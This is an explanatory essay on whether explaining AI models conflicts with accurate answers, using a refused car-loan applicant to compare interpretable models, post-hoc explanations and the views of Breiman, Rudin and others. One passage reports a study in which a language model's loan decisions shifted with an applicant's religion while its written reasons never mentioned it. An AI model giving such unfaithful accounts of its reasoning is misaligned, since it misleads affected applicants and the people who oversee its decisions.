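# Transparency versus truth in AI systems: when explaining a model conflicts with accurate answers

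## What accuracy, transparency and faithfulness mean

Lenders, hospitals and courts use AI systems to help decide loans, diagnoses and jail sentences. The people affected want the system's answer to be correct, and often want to know how it was reached. Statisticians and computer scientists have disagreed since at least 2001 about how much these two demands conflict.

Suppose a woman applies for a $15,000 car loan. The lender's model scores her below the cut-off, so the lender turns her down and sends a letter giving one reason: her debts are too high for her income. This is an ordinary reason for refusal. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, from Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the legislative history of Congress's 1976 amendments to US credit law, which lists "already over-extended" finances, a short residence in the area and a recent change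 of job as examples of what a refused applicant should learn.

Was the refusal right? And is debt the real reason for it?

Accuracy is how often a system's answers match the facts, and the fact that matters here is whether she would have repaid. The lender will never find out, because it did not lend her the money. It can check the model only against the applicants it accepted, so any accuracy figure for refusals is partly a guess. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system actually did. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, draw the same line under the names "decision accuracy" and "explanation accuracy", and they treat the two as independent. Four versions of the loan case, all with the same letter, show why:

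- She would have defaulted, and her debts did pull the score below the cut-off. The refusal is right and the reason is faithful.
- She would have defaulted, but the model marked her down for changing jobs and hardly used her debts. The refusal is right and the reason is false.
- She would have repaid. Her debts pulled the score down because the lender's file still listed a loan that she had paid off. The refusal is wrong and the reason is faithful.
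- She would have repaid, and the model marked her down for her postcode. The refusal is wrong and so is the reason.

She cannot tell these cases apart by reading the letter, because it is equally believable in each. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Too much debt" is plausible because everyone knows that lenders generally worry about debt, but that is not evidence about this model.

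The letter helps her most in the case of the paid-off loan, where the answer is wrong but the reason is faithful, because she can send proof of payment and get the lender to reverse the refusal. This ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed is called contestability. A faithful reason can also give her recourse, meaning something she can change to get a different decision next time. If the letter lists her debts as the reason but the real reason was her new job, she may spend months paying them down and barely move her score. So a false reason can harm her even when the refusal was correct. On paper, US lending rules prohibit this, since the official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

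Transparency is a looser notion than faithfulness. It means disclosing how a system works or how it reached a particular answer, and it depends on who receives the disclosure. A lender that published every number inside its model would be transparent to an engineer but would tell the applicant almost nothing. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, says that what is clear to a data scientist may also confuse other professionals, such as a judge or a regulator.

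### Three ways of producing a reason

Where the reason in the letter comes from depends on the kind of model the lender uses.

A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its whole calculation. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard in which everyone starts with 100 points, and the lender refuses anyone who ends below 60. Applicants lose 30 points for debt payments above 40% of income, 20 for less than a year in their current job, and 25 for a recent missed payment. The woman has high debts and a new job, so she scores 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. The scorecard shows why she was refused, without a second tool. A letter that mentions only her debt would still be incomplete, though true, because either deduction alone would have left her above the threshold, at 70 or 80.

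An opaque model is one whose calculation is too large or tangled for a person to follow. A random forest, for instance, may consist of a hundred decision trees that vote on each application, and no line in it subtracts 30 points for debt. The lender therefore runs a separate program after the decision to produce a post-hoc explanation, typically by feeding the model altered applications and recording how the score changes. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the answer, much like the scorecard's −30 and −20, or a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the answer ("with a year in your job, you would have got the loan"). Both follow directly from the scorecard's arithmetic, but the forest's attribution is an estimate, which can be wrong even when the forest's answer is right.

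Developers often have a language model write out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. This text reads like a loan officer's memo, which makes it more plausible than a column of numbers and makes the question of faithfulness more pressing. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models from 2025 act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They altered one attribute at a time and checked whether the decision changed and whether the written reasoning cited the attribute. In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Neither justification mentioned religion. Both cited the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as grounds for rejection and the other said good credit outweighed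 it. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The other six models mentioned religion too often for the researchers to count it as a hidden factor.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this is unsurprising, because a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of that process to consult. That doesn't seem a good enough reason to ignore such explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanations improved other models' predictions of what it would do, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that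 had been wrong without them. The findings are compatible, because a written reason can carry real information about how a model usually decides and still omit what decided a close case, though a refused applicant is quite likely to be a close case.

For language models, legibility also matters. Legibility is how easily a reader can check from a written solution whether its answer is correct. A proof can be legible without faithfully recording how the model found it.

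What each party gets to see also differs. For a lender that discloses what it reasonably can, the picture is roughly this:

| | Developer | Regulator | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | The whole calculation | The whole calculation, on request | The points in each case | The deductions that counted |
| Opaque model with a post-hoc explanation | Code, training data and internal numbers, but no calculation a person can follow | Documentation and test results | Estimated shares for each input | The top few estimated reasons |
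| Language model that writes its own reasons | Instructions and outputs; the internals only if it built the model | Logs, test results and written reasons | The written reasons | A letter that draws on them |

These parties want different things from an explanation. According to Phillips and colleagues, a system's builder wants to debug it or check the training data, while a regulator wants to know whether the system meets the rules. The applicant has the most at stake in the reason but sees the least in every row. This is partly for her convenience, since a short letter is easier to use than a technical file, and partly to protect the lender. Phillips and colleagues list the exposure of proprietary details among the risks of explaining, and warn that several harmless explanations can together reveal what none of them reveals alone.

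### Where the argument came from

Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001) is the best-known statement of the conflict. It divides statisticians into those who assume an equation for how nature produced the data (98%, by his estimate) and those who will use any algorithm that predicts well. In prediction, Breiman wrote, accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a letter-recognition task, a random forest cut the error rate from a single tree's 12.4% to 3.4%, but on diabetes records it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

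Breiman did not conclude that people must choose between interpretability and accuracy. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", he wrote, and he supported this with records of 155 hepatitis patients. Predicting that every patient would survive gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the readable method that doctors preferred, had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest 12.3%. The two methods also identified different variables as important. Breiman's point was that someone can understand a weak model perfectly and still get the wrong idea of the disease. This is one small data set, but the same reasoning applies to loans. The scorecard's reasons are faithful to the scorecard, but only its accuracy can show whether debt really predicts default among this lender's customers.

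Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, disputes that transparency and accuracy conflict. She argues that small, well-optimised models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy tabular data, and that Breiman compared his forests with an unoptimised kind of tree. His diabetes figures fit her argument, but his breast cancer figures fit it less well because the forest halved the error from 5.9% to 2.9%. A better tree might narrow that gap.

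In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI that took the conflict as its starting point. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha describe an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. They illustrate it with a "notional" graph, not based on measurements, in which deep learning is the most accurate method and the least explainable. The programme funded eleven development teams to pursue three strategies: changing deep learning so that it learns features people can understand, improving models that are readable from the start, and inferring a readable approximation of a black box from its inputs and outputs. The explanations were meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation. The teams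 were to judge explanations by their effect on these users, including their satisfaction, how well they did their task and how well they could predict the system's behaviour.

Most of those measures reveal little about faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with an invented example in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). In the example, a system highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg took the terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility" from earlier writers and insisted that the two be tested separately. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for example when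 a judge relies on one while weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also has to be tested like any other. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation names and seeing whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that such tests rest on questionable assumptions, including that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Breiman had trained one small neural network 100 times and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, each giving a different picture of the data. Equal error does not guarantee identical predictions, but his result still gives reason to doubt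 the assumption. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a single comma can change a language model's answer, while removing every emotional word from a review may not change how the model classifies its sentiment.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Nobody has settled how to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses their definition, calls this an open validation problem.

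### How explanation and accuracy can conflict

There are at least five ways that explaining a model can reduce accuracy or misrepresent the model. Some arise in the model and others in the people who read the explanation.

- The lender simplifies the model so that people can read it, and the simpler model misjudges more applicants.
- The lender keeps the complicated model and simplifies the explanation, until the reason in the letter is no longer what the model did.
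- The duty to explain changes the answer, as when training a language model to write solutions that are easy to check makes it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax.
- Applicants who know the rule change their behaviour to suit it, for instance by moving debts to a relative's name, and the score stops predicting who will repay.
- A loan officer accepts a wrong score because a fluent explanation came with it.

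## Four views on how to weigh accuracy against explanation

A lender that runs into these conflicts has four options. It can use the most accurate model it has and stop asking for explanations, use only models that people can read, keep an opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards, or ask only whether good reasons support a decision, regardless of how the model reached it. All four have serious defenders, most of whom write about medicine, where mistakes can kill and doctors have always used treatments they did not fully understand.

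### Accuracy first

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, names the philosopher Alex John London as one of several writers who think that a reliable system does not have to explain itself. London made his argument in 2019. It concerns medicine and runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why.
2. Where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than theory.
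3. Less accurate systems leave diseases undiagnosed and send healthy people for unnecessary tests.
4. So in such fields it is wrong to put explanation ahead of accuracy.

The first premise is hard to deny. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is sure even now why lithium steadies mood. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* adds that clinicians also use paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding them. The second premise draws on cases where a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

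The conclusion that accuracy should come first covers only fields where people know little about causes. Engineers know why a bridge stays up, so the public can fairly expect them to explain it. Lending falls somewhere in between, because people know roughly why heavy debts lead to default but have no theory of which borrower will lose her job next year.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, framed the choice as one between an opaque AI surgeon and a human surgeon who cures fewer patients. If the AI cures 90 patients in 100 and the human cures 80, anyone who insists on the human gives up ten cures in every hundred operations and should be able to say what those ten patients got in exchange. Hinton also doubts that people are much better at explaining themselves. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he gives the example of reading a handwritten digit, which people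 and neural networks can both do without being able to explain how.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam attacked explanations more directly in a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of explainable AI in health care. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports one of their points, that knowing how a model reached an answer is not in itself a reason to believe the answer. A heat map may show that a shadow on the left lung influenced the model's answer, but the doctor still doesn't know whether the shadow is a tumour. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi worried that explanations would lead doctors to over-trust bad advice. She thought doctors needed to know when a model was likely to be wrong, for example because its developers had trained it on a different population. She did see a use for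 explanations in audits, where specialists look for bias, so her objection is mostly to giving them to doctors at the bedside.

Thorough testing has to involve more than getting a high score on old data. Durán and Jongsma, whose defence of opaque medical AI Buijsman summarises, also want a system's outputs to be a sensible guide to the decision by expert standards. A program that scored criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it did well in a test, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Buijsman also reports Krishnan's argument that a regulator can check for discrimination by comparing a system's results across groups, without knowing how it works inside.

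Caruana and colleagues described a harder case in 2015. A neural network trained to predict pneumonia deaths learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die. This was true, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment, and a test on the same records would not have caught the mistake. Defenders of accuracy can reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the fault lies in using it for a different, untested task. That is fair, but someone has to notice that the tasks differ, which is easier with a model that people can read.

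Buijsman's main reply accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. Outcomes depend on the final decision, and in hospitals and banks a person usually stands between the model's output and that decision. Hinton's example leaves this person out, because his machine does the operation itself. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor would be right in 80. The doctor can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong and overrules 20 of them more or less at random. About 72 of the 80 remaining answers are right, as are about two of the 20 reversals. Together they get about 74 right, fewer than either would have alone. Overruling the model helps only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong, and a doctor who knows only the model's answer and its average accuracy will struggle to choose that well.

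Some defenders of accuracy have called a preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, suggests that the preference for an accurate black box may instead be the prejudice that harms patients.

People can also make the opposite mistake and stop checking an AI system's answers. Buijsman cites an experiment in which recruiters put in less effort and did worse with the more accurate of two AI systems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that this is a general pattern with language models, which they call the accuracy paradox. As measured accuracy rises, users assume that each answer is right and verify it less, so they are more exposed to the errors that remain. Li and colleagues want regulators to require other safeguards alongside accuracy, such as having models express uncertainty.

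Whether the paradox is real depends on how often the model errs and how many of its errors users catch. If a model errs in 10% of its answers and users catch four errors in five, then 2% of all answers mislead someone. Suppose the developer cuts the error rate to 4% and users relax so much that they catch only two errors in five. The share of misleading answers then rises slightly, to 2.4%. But if the error rate falls to 0.1%, at most 0.1% of answers can mislead someone, even if users catch no errors at all. Li and colleagues also worry about error rates of 0.1% or 0.2%. At that level, they have to argue instead that each rare error does far more damage, for instance because a lawyer files it in court unread. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that more answers mislead people.

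None of this yet shows that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that in most experiments the usual explanations barely changed how well people did. He thinks this is because they gave users no real understanding, and he points to a few studies in which tailor-made explanations reduced over-reliance. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test if every failure can be blamed on a bad explanation. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions despite these difficulties, the outcome-based objection to it no longer applies.

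His argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant who is refused a loan may accept every fact in her file and still think the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them. She can't challenge that conclusion if nobody can tell her what it was based on.

Other writers deny that only outcomes matter. Buijsman cites Vredenburgh, who argues that people have a right to defend their own interests on an informed basis, and need explanations to plan ahead and to hold others to account. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, when doctors consider withdrawing treatment from a very ill patient, they often end up in dispute with the family because nobody has made clear whether the treatment is hopeless or the hospital is rationing it. An opaque model may give a better prognosis than any doctor, but the family will still not know which reason applies.

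### Interpretable models only, where stakes are high

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that in most such cases the choice between accuracy and explanation never has to arise. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be as good as the model, and the lender could throw the model away. So if the lender still needs the model, any separate explanation of it is wrong somewhere.
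2. A person reading one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.
3. That is not good enough when the decision affects someone's health or liberty.
4. For most such decisions, developers can build an interpretable model that is about as accurate.
5. So they should build that model instead of explaining an opaque one.

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong". An explanation may predict a different answer from the model's. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is incorrect. It may also predict the same answer for a different reason. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race, beyond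 its correlation with age and criminal history, but outsiders have to guess because the calculation isn't public.

Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models. Judges have to combine a risk score with factors it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. They could learn it from a published list of inputs, but they would need to see the weights to know how much to add for a worse crime. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), and such errors sometimes change bail decisions. But this last objection is to long forms, and it wouldn't apply to an opaque model with four inputs.

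Rudin gives a largely commercial explanation for why courts and hospitals buy opaque models. By her account, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does, but a company would struggle to charge for something so simple.

The view does not cover every use of AI. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) separates high-stakes decisions from the low-stakes ones around which the field developed, such as reading handwriting or placing advertisements. For high-stakes decisions, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box, and doubts that anyone has ever met that burden. One of its examples comes from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

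The best reply to Rudin is that her first step shows only that a short explanation can't reproduce the whole model. A short statement about one decision can still be true. For example, "With $200 a month less in debt payments, this model would have approved you" may be exactly true, and the lender can check it by running the model again with that one change. The statement couldn't replace the model, because it covers only one applicant.

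Rudin also says that someone who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the black box either. This doesn't follow, because a bad explanation is only a reason to ignore the explanation. The lender can still test the model's accuracy without one, as London argues it should.

The remaining step, the fourth, is a claim about data. Rudin allows that some high-stakes field might need a black box, but says she has not come across one in her own work on health, criminal justice, energy and finance. She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because a readable model lets its developers find errors in the data. If she is right, her rule sacrifices almost no accuracy, but where she is wrong, patients or borrowers are harmed by less accurate models, and Hinton's question about the ten lost cures still applies.

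### Explaining the opaque model afterwards

The third view holds that every explanation serves a purpose and may leave out whatever that purpose does not require, as a road map leaves out trees. Its defenders add that people who use an opaque model have several purposes, that quite simple explanations can serve many of them, and that a complete explanation is not worth the loss of an accurate model. They conclude that the lender should keep the model and fit explanations to the people who need them.

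The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, suit different needs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple formula to the model's answers on slightly altered copies of one loan application, so the formula holds only for cases close to the original. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), divides the gap between one applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. If the average applicant scores 70 and a woman applying for a car loan scores 50, the shares must add up to −20, perhaps −15 for her debts and −5 for her new job. Both methods produce feature attributions, which could help a loan officer see which inputs mattered.

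Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. According to Buijsman, they did so partly to give people recourse. For this purpose, a rejected loan applicant needs to know only what would have got her the loan, not how the model works.

Hatherley and colleagues give the fullest recent defence of post-hoc explanations. They grant Rudin that such explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on explanations from human experts, who often misdescribe how they reached a judgement. A doctor who can predict how a model's output will change when its inputs change understands something about the model, even without understanding its mathematics. Hatherley and colleagues also reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that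 the black box is a single problem with a single solution. They propose also telling users who built the system and how reliable it is, and slowing them down, for instance by making them wait thirty seconds or give their own judgement before they see the machine's.

The comparison with science is the weakest part of this defence. A physicist who ignores friction knows roughly when it will matter, but a loan officer reading a list of attributions does not know whether the list is wrong in this case, which was Rudin's second premise. The comparison with human experts also has a gap. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* agrees that the human brain is a black box whose owner rationalises after the fact, but points out that one can question a person about the decision. One cannot do this with an attribution score. One can with a language model, though its replies may be no more faithful than its first answer.

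It also matters whose purpose an explanation serves. If a hospital wants its doctors to feel comfortable with a system, a plausible explanation will achieve that whether or not it is faithful. Hatherley and colleagues cite Babic and colleagues, who call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy people's wish to question a system without improving their understanding of it. "Suited to a purpose" is therefore a safe standard only when someone specifies the purpose and checks that the explanation achieves it. For recourse, that means checking whether applicants who follow the advice then get the loan.

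Rudin's position is closer to this than her title suggests. She accepts that many explanation methods compute useful summaries of a model's predictions, and proposes calling them "summaries" or "trends" rather than explanations. A developer looking for patterns across thousands of applications could use them just as well under that name, but they would not give the refused applicant what she needs, because a trend among other applicants is not the reason for her refusal.

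### Reasons that support the answer

Courts suggest a different standard. The argument goes like this:

1. An appeal court reads the judge's written reasons and asks whether the evidence and the law support them. Nobody examines the judge's brain.
2. This protects the losing side, because other people can check the reasons and overturn the decision if the reasons fail.
3. A neural network is no more hidden than a brain.
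4. So an institution that uses AI owes people good reasons for its decisions, and need not show how the model calculated its answer.

A mathematical proof fully meets this standard, because anyone competent can check each step, however the prover found it. Chan comes close to the same idea in medicine. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), he gives two conditions that would permit the use of an opaque system, one of which is that the physician can confirm its answer independently. He compares this to using a spelling checker, where the writer may have missed a mistake but can recognize it once the program marks it.

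Buijsman, who has argued for explanation, reaches a similar position. He ultimately wants people to be able to explain the decision, and he thinks they can do so even with help from an opaque model, as long as the model's output is not itself the decision. In one of his examples, a system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run but doesn't say whether the patient has it. The doctor then decides from test results that any other doctor can read. In another, a health insurer's system pays the claims that score well and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without seeing any AI output, so every customer whose claim is rejected can talk to the person who rejected it.

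This can sacrifice accuracy, a drawback that Buijsman's examples make easy to miss. If the car lender copied the insurer, the model would approve the easy applications and a loan officer would decide the woman's case unaided. The officer could tell her the actual reason for the refusal. But the refusal would be only as accurate as the officer's judgment, and the lender would have stopped using its better predictor on the applications where it might matter most. Chan's condition has the same drawback, because it lets a doctor accept only the answers she can confirm and rules out those that a machine gets right for reasons nobody can check.

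Loan decisions are also much less like proofs than this view requires. Nothing in the file proves that the woman would default, so the reasons can only show that refusal is reasonable, and a long file will often contain reasonable grounds for approval too. Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite decisions on the two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, and a reviewer who saw either justification alone might well have accepted it. The reviewer would have had to compare the two to see that the debt-to-income ratio had not decided the outcome.

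Hatherley and colleagues accept that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision, but they raise the main difficulty with this view in a footnote. A manager turns down a proposed upgrade, saying there is no money. That is true, so the justification is sound. But his actual worry is that the upgrade would change his own job, and he would refuse again if the money turned up. People can't plan around the reason he gave. The borrower whose letter cites her debts, when the model had marked her down for her new job, is in the same position.

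A defender of the judicial standard can answer that courts are expected to treat like cases alike, so the reasons a court gives today limit what it can decide later. A lender could bind itself in the same way. If it rejected an applicant because their debt was above 40% of income, it would have to lend to an otherwise identical applicant with debt below 40%, whatever the model predicts. This would make the stated reasons true. But it would also turn them, case by case, into a set of published rules that override the model, leaving the lender with something much like the scorecard Rudin wanted it to use.

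### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement would survive any experiment. Vredenburgh's claim that people have a right to an explanation does not depend on whether explanations improve decisions. Most of the rest turns on questions that researchers can investigate:

- How much accuracy does an interpretable model lose on a given task? If the answer is none, the accuracy-first view has no reason to resist Rudin. If reading scans with a simple model means missing tumours, her rule is very hard to defend there.
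- Can a short explanation be completely true of one decision, and how often are the explanations now in use false? The third view can live with omissions, but a borrower cannot use a false reason.
- When a language model writes out its reasons, do they match what produced the answer, and does having to write them change the answer? The judicial standard can tolerate a mismatch in a proof much better than in a loan.
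- Does a model stay accurate once people know its rules? Rudin's proposal exposes the most to applicants who want to game the system, and an opaque model with no explanations exposes the least.
- Do people decide better when they see an explanation next to the answer? Hatherley and colleagues and Buijsman both cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin. Hatherley and colleagues cite it because explanations helped users to predict how the model would respond to changed inputs, and Buijsman lists it among studies in which explanations did little or nothing for reliance and performance. Both can be right, since people may understand a model better and still not know when to overrule it.

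## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Breiman's results suggest that whether interpretable models are less accurate depends on the data, since his random forest easily beat a single tree at recognising letters but barely did so at predicting diabetes. Rudin explains such differences by how random the outcome is, and calls problems with more random outcomes noisy. A picture of a Q always shows a Q, so a better model can get almost every letter right. But if two patients have identical records and only one develops diabetes, no model can be right about both. Her distinction also helps explain Breiman's breast cancer figures, which fitted her argument poorly. A tumour is already malignant or benign when doctors take the measurements, so a more complicated model has more to find.

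### Tables of records

Predicting outcomes from credit files, criminal records and clinical scores is mostly a noisy problem. Suppose 100 borrowers have exactly the same file as the woman who wants a car loan, and 20 of them will default because they fall ill or lose their jobs. The best any model can do is predict that all 100 will repay and be wrong about 20. A scorecard can make that prediction as well as a neural network can.

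This limits what a complicated model can gain, but it doesn't show that a simple one will do as well. Perhaps default depends on some intricate combination of inputs that no scorecard can express. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, approach the problem by asking how many good models there are. They study the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data. (Breiman borrowed the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.) In symbols:

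R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the family of models being considered, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of F that lies in the Rashomon set.

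When the ratio is large, the set probably contains at least one simple model. In one of the paper's examples, F contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are scattered randomly through F, the chance that at least one is good is over 99%.

Simple models aren't really scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues admit that the example is artificial. For some tasks, every simple model may be bad. They also prove, under more realistic assumptions, that a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model if every complicated model has a simple one close to it and a small change to a model causes only a small change in its error. But the guarantee of accuracy on new cases depends on the models' true error rates, which nobody can measure directly. So the theory gives a developer a good reason to look for an accurate simple model but doesn't guarantee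 that one exists.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the developer can judge with little effort whether the search is worthwhile by running several quite different methods, such as a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. If they all do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and an accurate simple model may well exist.

Why should the set be large for loans or bail in particular? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace it to noise, in four steps:

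1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample of cases to the next.
2. A complicated model therefore fits accidents in its training data and does worse on new cases.
3. The developer notices this when testing on cases held back from training, and switches to a simpler family of models, such as shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models come close to the best one.

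The researchers found the pattern described in the fourth step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also added random errors to the outcomes in four real datasets. As they added more errors, the trees that did best in testing became shallower.

The argument gets weaker as the data grow, though. The paper sets an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on old cases and its error on new ones, and the noise term in that limit shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. With 100 times as many records, that term is about a tenth as large, and a complicated model has a better chance of learning a real but subtle pattern. A hospital with 2,000 patients is therefore a better candidate for a simple model than a card company with 50 million accounts, even if their outcomes are equally random.

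A simple model also need not be as crude as a scorecard. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(time in job) + f₃(missed payments)

In a linear model each of these curves has to be a straight line, so every extra year of age must change the predicted risk by the same amount. Rudin says she knows of no criminal justice or health care model for which that would be appropriate. The risk that someone reoffends should fall with age and then level off, and an additive model can represent that curve. A person can still follow the whole calculation by looking up each input on its own graph and adding the numbers. A purely additive model can't represent an interaction, such as heavy debts that raise the risk only for people in a new job. Developers can add a separate term for that pair of inputs, but each added term makes the model harder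 to read.

In the pneumonia case from Caruana and colleagues, the additive model had a term for asthma that lowered the predicted risk of death. A doctor who saw this term would know at once that something was wrong, and could trace the mistake to the intensive care that asthma patients had received. The developers could then remove or correct that one term. In a neural network, there is no single place where anyone could see or fix the same mistake. Correcting the term would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the hospital's old records but safer for deciding whom to send home, so measured accuracy isn't always the right thing to protect. The method relies on someone recognising the mistake, which was easy here because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. Doctors might not notice a misleading curve for an obscure blood test.

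Rudin had a similar experience when her team used dispatchers' typed notes and cable records to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power company's engineers could understand the regression, they could point out problems in the data, and fixing these made the predictions more accurate.

These are individual cases, and Rudin has spent much of her career arguing for interpretable models. In 2023, the business school INSEAD publicised a broader comparison. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that researchers compared readable and opaque models on nearly 100 standard classification datasets, from areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. The readable models were small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple linear models. The opaque ones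 included forests of hundreds or thousands of trees and deep neural networks. For almost 70% of the datasets, a readable model could replace the opaque one with no loss of accuracy.

In the other 30% or so of datasets, the readable models were less accurate, but a count of datasets doesn't show by how much. The 30% may be too high, because the description of the readable models doesn't mention the additive models that Rudin recommends. For large companies it may be too low, because researchers' standard datasets tend to be smaller than a bank's own records. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. INSEAD Knowledge cites an earlier loan model, simple enough for an ordinary customer to understand, that was just under 1% less accurate than its opaque equivalent. If that means one percentage point, a lender with a million applications would make up to 10,000 more mistakes.

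The INSEAD comparison covers only methods that existed by 2023, and newer methods for tabular data may have raised or lowered the 30% figure. In 2025 Rudin still held that complicated neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems". She supports this with the theory above and earlier studies, so it is best read as an expert's judgement.

### Images

An additive model is useless for most pictures because the individual pixels mean nothing. In a model that predicts cancer from scans, the first curve would show how the risk changes with the brightness of the top left pixel. If the patient moved an inch to the side, every curve would describe a different part of the body. Images also tend to be less noisy than loan files. As Rudin points out, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a complicated model can gain a lot of accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge concedes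 that opaque models may be better for images, audio and video, and may sometimes be the only feasible choice for tasks such as face recognition or diagnosis from scans.

Some image problems have less certain answers than others. Whether a scan shows a tumour today is close to a settled fact, but whether the patient will be alive in five years is as noisy as whether a borrower will repay. For the five-year prediction, an opaque network may have little advantage over a short formula based on a few features a radiologist can see.

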